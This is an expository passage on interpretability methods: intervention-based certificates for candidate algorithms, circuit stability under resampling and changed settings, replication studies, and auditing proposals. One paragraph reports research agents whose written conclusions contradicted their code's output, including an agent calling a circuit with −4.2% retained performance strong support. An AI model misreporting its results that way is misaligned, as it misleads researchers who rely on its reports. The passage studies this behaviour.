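The procedure stops when no permitted intervention within a chosen limit can distinguish any two remaining candidates. If the true algorithm was among the original candidates, it remains, because it never makes a wrong prediction. Any other remaining candidates agree with it on every permitted intervention within the limit, so any of them can predict the network's behaviour in that range. In the simplified version, six interventions were always enough when the limit was two changes. Each intervention gives a yes-or-no answer, so no method could guarantee to separate 64 distinguishable candidates with fewer than six.

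In the main version, colour varies continuously and predictions count as agreeing if they are within 0.05. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 of the roughly 212 permitted interventions per image. Their total cost was 4.0, compared with 33.9 for random selection with the same stopping rule. The study then ran every permitted intervention to check the results. When the true algorithm was among the candidates, every certificate was correct in all 1,728 runs.

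The average of 13.6 interventions applies to a narrow claim. Each certificate covers one image, and the cost limit allowed only moderate changes of colour, not the replacement of a digit. Doubling the limit raised the average to 37.6. The networks also had a separate unit for each digit, so it was clear where to intervene. With a language model, a researcher would first have to find an alignment and write down a credible set of candidates.

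If the true algorithm is missing from the set, the procedure can stop with a false certificate and give no warning. The study tested this with "bypass" networks. In every candidate algorithm, a particular unit determined which digit to select, but the bypass networks used a separate pathway, so changing the unit had no effect. The candidates all predicted the same result from changing the unit, so testing that prediction would not have helped the procedure choose among them. With interventions inside the network and the larger cost limit, 97% of runs on these networks ended in a false certificate.

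Twenty additional interventions, chosen at random, refuted 69% of these false certificates. If every false certificate gave wrong predictions for the same share of permitted interventions, that share would be about 6%, and catching 95% of the false certificates would take about 50 random interventions. A researcher therefore needs separating interventions to distinguish efficiently among the algorithms she has thought of, and random ones for a chance of discovering that they are all wrong.

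### Choosing among the survivors

When several algorithms pass, a common response is to prefer the simplest. This is sensible when one explanation merely adds unnecessary parts to another, but less convincing when the explanations propose different mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra node is reason enough to dismiss an entirely different explanation, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation.

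An algorithm's simplicity also depends on which steps count as basic. The representation algorithm takes three lines if matrix multiplication is a single step, and many more if the description has to include how neurons do it. Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to favour representations with smaller matrices, but the networks often learned larger ones. The networks also learned one representation with 4-by-4 matrices much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues could explain the difference, since the first needs as few as 25 neurons and the second at least 100. Simplicity was therefore a useful guide only once researchers knew how the network used its neurons, which an explanation is supposed to establish.

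A second option is to report every algorithm that passes the test. This is the most honest description of the evidence, and it matters most when someone will rely on the explanation without repeating the analysis. Mahale makes a related point about explanations filed as evidence, where non-identifiability may have different consequences than in a research paper. However, nobody could use a list of 45,000 explanations. It would be more useful to report the predictions that all the passing algorithms share and give an example of an intervention on which they disagree. Even then, the report would cover only the candidates included in the analysis.

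The third reply is that several explanations can be acceptable because people use them for different purposes. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If two algorithms agree on every possible intervention, the choice between them seems to matter little. But most of the rival algorithms in this section agree only on the tests that someone ran. "It uses shape" and "it uses colour" are equally good explanations of a digit network for someone who will only show it ordinary images, but they make opposite predictions about a large digit in green ink.

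## Replications and reanalyses

When researchers repeat an analysis and get a different answer, the meaning of the difference depends on what they changed. For example, the claim that GPT-2 small uses the three-step algorithm for indirect object identification (IOI) rests on a sample of prompts, a search and scoring method, a family of sentences and one trained network. A researcher can change any of these and keep the rest.

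| What changes | Part of the claim under test | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The sample, with new inputs of the same kind | The reported circuit, alignment or score, as an estimate | The sample was too small, or the search picks up noise |
| The settings, such as the ablation or search method | Whether the result describes the network or the analysis | The claim holds only under certain settings |
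| The prompts, with other words or sentence forms | The range of inputs the claim covers | The claim is too broad |
| The network | Whether other networks use the same algorithm | The algorithm isn't universal, though the original claim may still be true |

Rerunning the published code on the original data is easier than any of these, but it mostly confirms that the code produces the reported numbers.

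### New samples of the same inputs

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when only the data change. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on the IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement tasks.

One study first tested single connections in GPT-2 small. For each input, it replaced one connection's value with its value on a corrupted input and recorded how much the output changed. Across inputs, the standard deviation of this effect was often about half its mean, so averaging over 100 inputs would reduce the standard error to about 5% of the mean. However, most searches for important connections save time by estimating the effects from gradients, and the standard deviation of those estimates often exceeded their mean. A search also keeps or discards each connection by comparing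 its average effect with a cut-off, so a connection just above the cut-off in one sample can fall just below it in another.

To compare the resulting circuits, Méloux and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two circuits of 20 connections that share 15 have 25 distinct connections between them, so their index is 0.6.

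Méloux and colleagues varied the data in three ways. First, they drew 100 bootstrap samples for each model and task and repeated the whole search on each. A bootstrap sample stands in for new data when only one dataset is available. It contains as many inputs as the original dataset, drawn from it at random with replacement, so about 63% of the original inputs appear and some appear several times. Second, they generated entirely new datasets. Third, they paraphrased the prompts for IOI and greater-than.

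| Average Jaccard index | Bootstrap samples | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models and tasks tested | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

An index of 0.561 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. Oddly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than writing new ones did. This may be partly because a bootstrap can overstate instability. The original dataset already differs from the population by chance, and resampling it adds more random variation.

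Suppose a connection's true average effect is two standard errors above the cut-off, and sampling errors are roughly normal. Two new datasets of the original size will disagree about including the connection about 4% of the time. Two bootstrap samples of the original dataset will disagree about 11% of the time, because the estimated effect in that dataset may be close to the cut-off. For a connection exactly at the cut-off, the bias reverses, and new datasets disagree 50% of the time while bootstrap samples disagree 33% of the time. A bootstrap therefore makes circuits look too unstable when most connections have true effects well above or well below the cut-off.

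On IOI, Llama-3.2-1B's bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of inputs, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. Repeated inputs alone seem unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the original dataset may have differed from the new ones in some other way.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a minimum average index of 0.8, over at least 100 bootstrap samples, for calling a circuit stable. Only one of their eight combinations of model and task meets it: GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, which scores 1.00 because its circuits all consist of the same single connection. GPT-2 small's IOI circuits fail on bootstrap samples but would pass on new datasets, so a minimum means little unless it specifies the kind of resampling. New datasets are the better choice for a task like IOI, where a program can write any number of prompts. The index also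 counts every connection equally, so a circuit with a stable core could fail because its peripheral connections vary, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge.

Some of the instability is avoidable because it comes from the gradient estimates. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) compared a standard search method with their own, using four samples of 1,000 distinct prompts from a pool of about 10,000. Both methods move the input gradually from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. The standard method multiplies a connection's total change by its average gradient along the way, while the new one multiplies each small change by the gradient at that step.

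The difference matters when a connection's value changes only early on. Suppose the value rises by 1 in the first of two steps, when the gradient is 4, then stays constant in the second, when the gradient is 0. The connection's real contribution is 4, but the standard method multiplies the total change of 1 by the average gradient of 2 to get 2, and would rank it below a connection that contributes a steady 3. Compared with the standard method, the new one produced circuits that overlapped as much or more across samples and were about as faithful.

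All these experiments tested circuits, which don't specify what their parts compute. An equivalent test of a hypothesized algorithm would refit the alignment on each new sample and check whether the directions stay the same. Stable interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would not be enough, since different directions can have the same IIA.

### Other defensible settings

Results can depend on which reasonable analysis a researcher chooses, and a larger sample does not fix this. Méloux and colleagues searched for greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small under 330 combinations of data and settings. Of the model's 32,491 connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, but only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

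Mahale took this further with a preregistered grid of 15,840 analyses of IOI in GPT-2 small. The grid varied the search method, ablation, corrupted prompts, metric, size threshold, prompt wording and the random seed that selects the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Fixed code then turned each circuit into a short statement, of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act, about which layers dominate (early, middle or late) and whether the circuit involves few or many components.

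Only 7,561 analyses produced a statement. In the other 52.3%, no circuit met the threshold. The discard rate was 0.3% for a metric based on the damage from removing a circuit and 78% for one based on how well the circuit works alone. The first metric therefore accounted for 52% of the remaining analyses instead of the planned 25%, so the results don't represent the whole grid.

The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs of analyses, where the maximum with nine possible statements is about 89%. The most common statement, that early layers dominate and many components take part, came from 41.1% of the analyses. The second most common, that late layers dominate and few components take part, came from 28.5%.

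Mahale regards these two statements as contradictory, but they may describe different amounts of the same process. The published IOI circuit runs from early layers that detect the repeated name to late layers that output the other one. A search that keeps ten connections may find only the last step, while one that keeps thousands includes the earlier ones. Circuit size does account for much of the disagreement:

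| Pairs of analyses compared | Statements differ, discovered circuits | Statements differ, random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes together | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Same size only | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Same size, statement mentions only the layers | 27.1% | 38.2% |

Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones are steadier overall than the random ones, so the searches do find something real about the network. Random circuits look steadier in the first row because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component and always produces the same statement.

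The 27% figure is low partly because all the discovered circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections produced the same statement, and pairs of these circuits make up about 40% of the same-size pairs. Statements differ in about 45% of the remaining same-size pairs. Circuit size therefore accounts for a large part of the disagreement, but not all of it.

No single choice accounts for the rest. Fixing the metric, the most influential choice, lowered the overall rate from 73.2% to 59.4%. Fixing the seed, and with it the sample of prompts, lowered it only to 73.1%. Sampling error in this study was therefore trivial compared with the effect of the researcher's choices, which fits what Miller and colleagues found when they varied the ablation.

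The study covers one model and one task, and none of its statements are about an algorithm. Two researchers could disagree about which layers dominate and still agree that the network removes the repeated name. Mahale also preregistered a smaller version of the grid for a second model, Pythia-160m, with replication criteria. He had not run it when he published the study in August 2026, and no results seem to have appeared by early December.

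### Other prompts

Low overlap between circuits matters less if the circuits do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by changing the words in a copying task but not the task itself. Given a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the model has to answer "D". They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control that followed natural word frequencies. They ran three independent searches for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

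Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, by 0.013 to 0.032 on the Jaccard index. But repeated searches within the same band also found very different circuits, with an average overlap of only 0.385 in the largest model. Someone comparing only the circuits' structure might therefore conclude that the network handles rare and common words differently, or even that each search found a different mechanism.

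However, functional tests suggest that the supposedly specialized connections are useful across bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and 73.3 on the others. Circuits also worked about as well on test prompts from another search as on those from their own. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

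A finding of no difference is informative only if the method could have detected one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks both to copy an answer from the prompt and to look one up in a memorized table, with the prompt's first token indicating which rule to use. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the networks used different components for the two rules. In those six, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and circuits for different rules by 0.211, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This is good evidence that the method can detect separate mechanisms, although the difference between copying and memorizing is much larger than any likely difference between rare and common words.

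They also report an IIA of at least 0.94 for swaps between frequency bands in the four larger models, almost the same as for swaps within a band. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each swap copied the network's whole state at the final position, and the peak score came from a late layer, where that state probably already contains the answer. Swapping an intermediate result, such as the position of the earlier match, would be a better test of whether the steps are the same.

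Changing the form of a sentence may affect which circuit is found more than changing its words does. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts in GPT-2 small, using several sentence templates. The circuits fell into two groups according to template. They overlapped substantially within each group and almost not at all between groups. Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, and that it may be impossible to find one circuit for a task people can phrase in countless ways. They may be right, but the results from the copying task show that low overlap is weak evidence of different mechanisms. Running each group's circuits on the other group's prompts would be more informative.

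Some findings depend on the text used to test them. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a preregistered study of the language model Mamba-2, repeated 102 of its tests on a second collection of documents. As a result, it limited its finding about newlines to the original collection.

### When circuits agree no more than chance

Mahale's study contains what looks like a direct objection to the idea of many circuits with one mechanism. Using the same measures as Bayat Makou and colleagues, he checked whether pairs of IOI circuits were right and wrong on the same prompts. They agreed 60.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects this for the agreement expected by chance:

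$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected from each circuit's accuracy alone. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Mahale reports a value of 0.015 and concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

The copying circuits also have low kappas. In the four larger models, kappa was near zero for pairs from the same frequency band and 0.15 to 0.27 for pairs from different bands. These pairs agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts, well above 60.3%, but most of the difference in raw agreement reflects the higher accuracy of the copying circuits.

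A kappa near zero can also have different causes. Suppose two circuits carry out the same algorithm and are each right on 95% of prompts, with errors caused by unrelated disturbances from the ablation. They will agree on 90.5% of prompts, which is the rate expected by chance, so kappa will be zero. Two circuits that guess between two names will also have a kappa of zero, but because neither does the task.

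Both situations probably occur in Mahale's grid, where accuracy ranged from about 51% for the smallest circuits to 95% for the largest. A third of the surviving analyses produced circuits with only ten connections. If accuracy measures how often a circuit prefers the correct one of two names, as is usual for IOI, those circuits were close to guessing. Disagreement among them is evidence that the settings often produce useless circuits, but it is weak evidence about whether the working ones share a mechanism.

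The studies also asked different questions. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search settings fixed and changed the words, whereas Mahale changed the settings. One set of settings could keep finding interchangeable circuits while another finds circuits that do something else. Several additional measurements would help to reconcile the results:

- Compare only IOI circuits of similar size that reproduce the full model well, and score them all with the same ablation.
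- Compare the size of the correct name's lead on each prompt, which contains more information than right or wrong.
- Run each circuit twice with different replacement values. If a circuit's errors don't match its own errors on the second run, two circuits with the same mechanism can't do much better.
- Swap intermediate values, such as which name occurs twice, and check whether both circuits respond as the algorithm predicts.

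The last of these is the most directly relevant to an implementation claim. Two circuits could both remove the repeated name but make unrelated errors, or they could make similar errors because both omit the same component.

### Other networks

A claim about one network can be true even if another network works differently. Testing more networks matters when researchers make a general claim, such as that language models copy text with induction heads.

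*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) includes a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, who reliably found induction heads in small two-layer transformers. He replaced an induction head's attention with an idealized pattern that looked for an earlier copy of the current token. This recovered about 65% of the loss difference caused by removing the head, and allowing longer matches recovered another 10%. Redwood's later causal scrubbing experiments also scored better when the hypothesis included several preceding tokens. The basic account therefore held up in new networks, but both tests showed that it was incomplete without these longer matches.

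*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, it found that the algorithms stayed stable while individual components changed. They caution that the study compared whole attention heads and did not test whether the changes in components affected what the circuits did.

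Researchers also need to say what would count as the same finding in a new network, since layer 9 in one model has no exact counterpart in another. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) distinguishes several possibilities. A component might have the same function in both networks, appear at a similar point in training, or occupy a similar position. Function matters most for an implementation claim, so the new network should pass the same interchange intervention tests, even if the variables are located elsewhere.

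### Few direct replications

Few researchers have directly replicated published IIA or causal scrubbing results. No independent team seems to have published a repeat of the Alpaca study or of Redwood's parentheses experiment. The closest case is probably hierarchical equality, a toy task on which Sutter and colleagues trained a new network and, using rotations, found roughly the same pattern of IIA across layers. Their purpose was to compare rotations with more flexible maps.

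Other replications have tested related claims. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a blog post, describes a basic replication, on new tasks, of work on circuits in networks whose weights are mostly zero. It presents evidence that the pruning method can produce circuits that were not really present in the original model. Second Look Research, a group that replicates AI safety studies, ran a replication fellowship in summer 2026. The examples in its post *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release* concern models' written reasoning and the effect of adding filler tokens, not IIA or causal scrubbing.

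AI agents could make replication much less work. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) gave research agents ten well-established results from the interpretability literature to replicate, then checked whether their conclusions matched their code's output. In one example, an agent wrote that a circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. An agent's report of a successful replication is therefore weak evidence until someone checks it against the code's output.

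A direct replication of an IIA study could be small. Another team could test the claim about the network by scoring the published alignment on a few hundred new swaps. If the score held up, they could then test the method that produced the claim by refitting the alignment from scratch and checking whether the search finds the same one.

### Proposals for auditing

One reason for the shortage is that researchers face deadlines for novel papers and get little credit for checking part of someone else's, as Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. Useful checks often appear in forum comments, chat servers and private messages, where other researchers may never find them. Their main example is the dispute over group multiplication, which took a third paper to resolve.

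One proposal is a shared platform that would let researchers post replications, failed experiments, partial results and criticisms at any time, alongside ordinary peer review. Contributors would get visible credit for small pieces of work, much as programmers do on GitHub. Pages on particular claims would collect the evidence for and against each.

The platform would also host guidelines that users could debate and revise. Early examples include testing a method on random networks, trying several kinds of corrupted prompt, and reporting results on random samples rather than favourable cases. Lan and colleagues cite precedents in other fields, such as the reporting standard that biologists adopted in 2001 for microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once.

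Their third proposal is to record what each claim depends on, down to individual experiments and plots. If an assumption proved false, software would lower the estimated probability of every claim that relied on it and alert the people following those claims. For example, it would alert anyone relying on an IIA score whose baseline was found to be wrong. AI agents could trace these dependencies and rerun code, and people would check the results.

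The guidelines are still too general to decide hard cases. "Test against a random network" doesn't specify how far a score must exceed the random one, or what to conclude when two valid ablations disagree. Mahale proposes a more exact rule in response. Whoever files a claim should list the defensible settings, publish the code that turns circuits into statements, and report how often the most common statement appears. A regulator would then accept the claim only if that share reached a set level, such as 80%. For IOI, the most common statement appeared 41.1% of the time.

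This rule is easy to apply, but the person filing the claim chooses the settings and could leave out unfavorable ones. The rule also favors vague statements, since analyses will usually agree more often on a statement with fewer possible values. And analyses can agree on a false claim. If every analyst used prompts on which the one-sided network looks perfect, they would all report the wrong algorithm.

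Lan and colleagues expect some researchers to object that standards would restrict a young field. They reply that guidelines should be minimal and open to change, and that passing a checklist should not count as proof of quality. The more immediate difficulty is that the platform depends on active users, and they say they have not yet recruited them. They plan to test interest through surveys and workshops.
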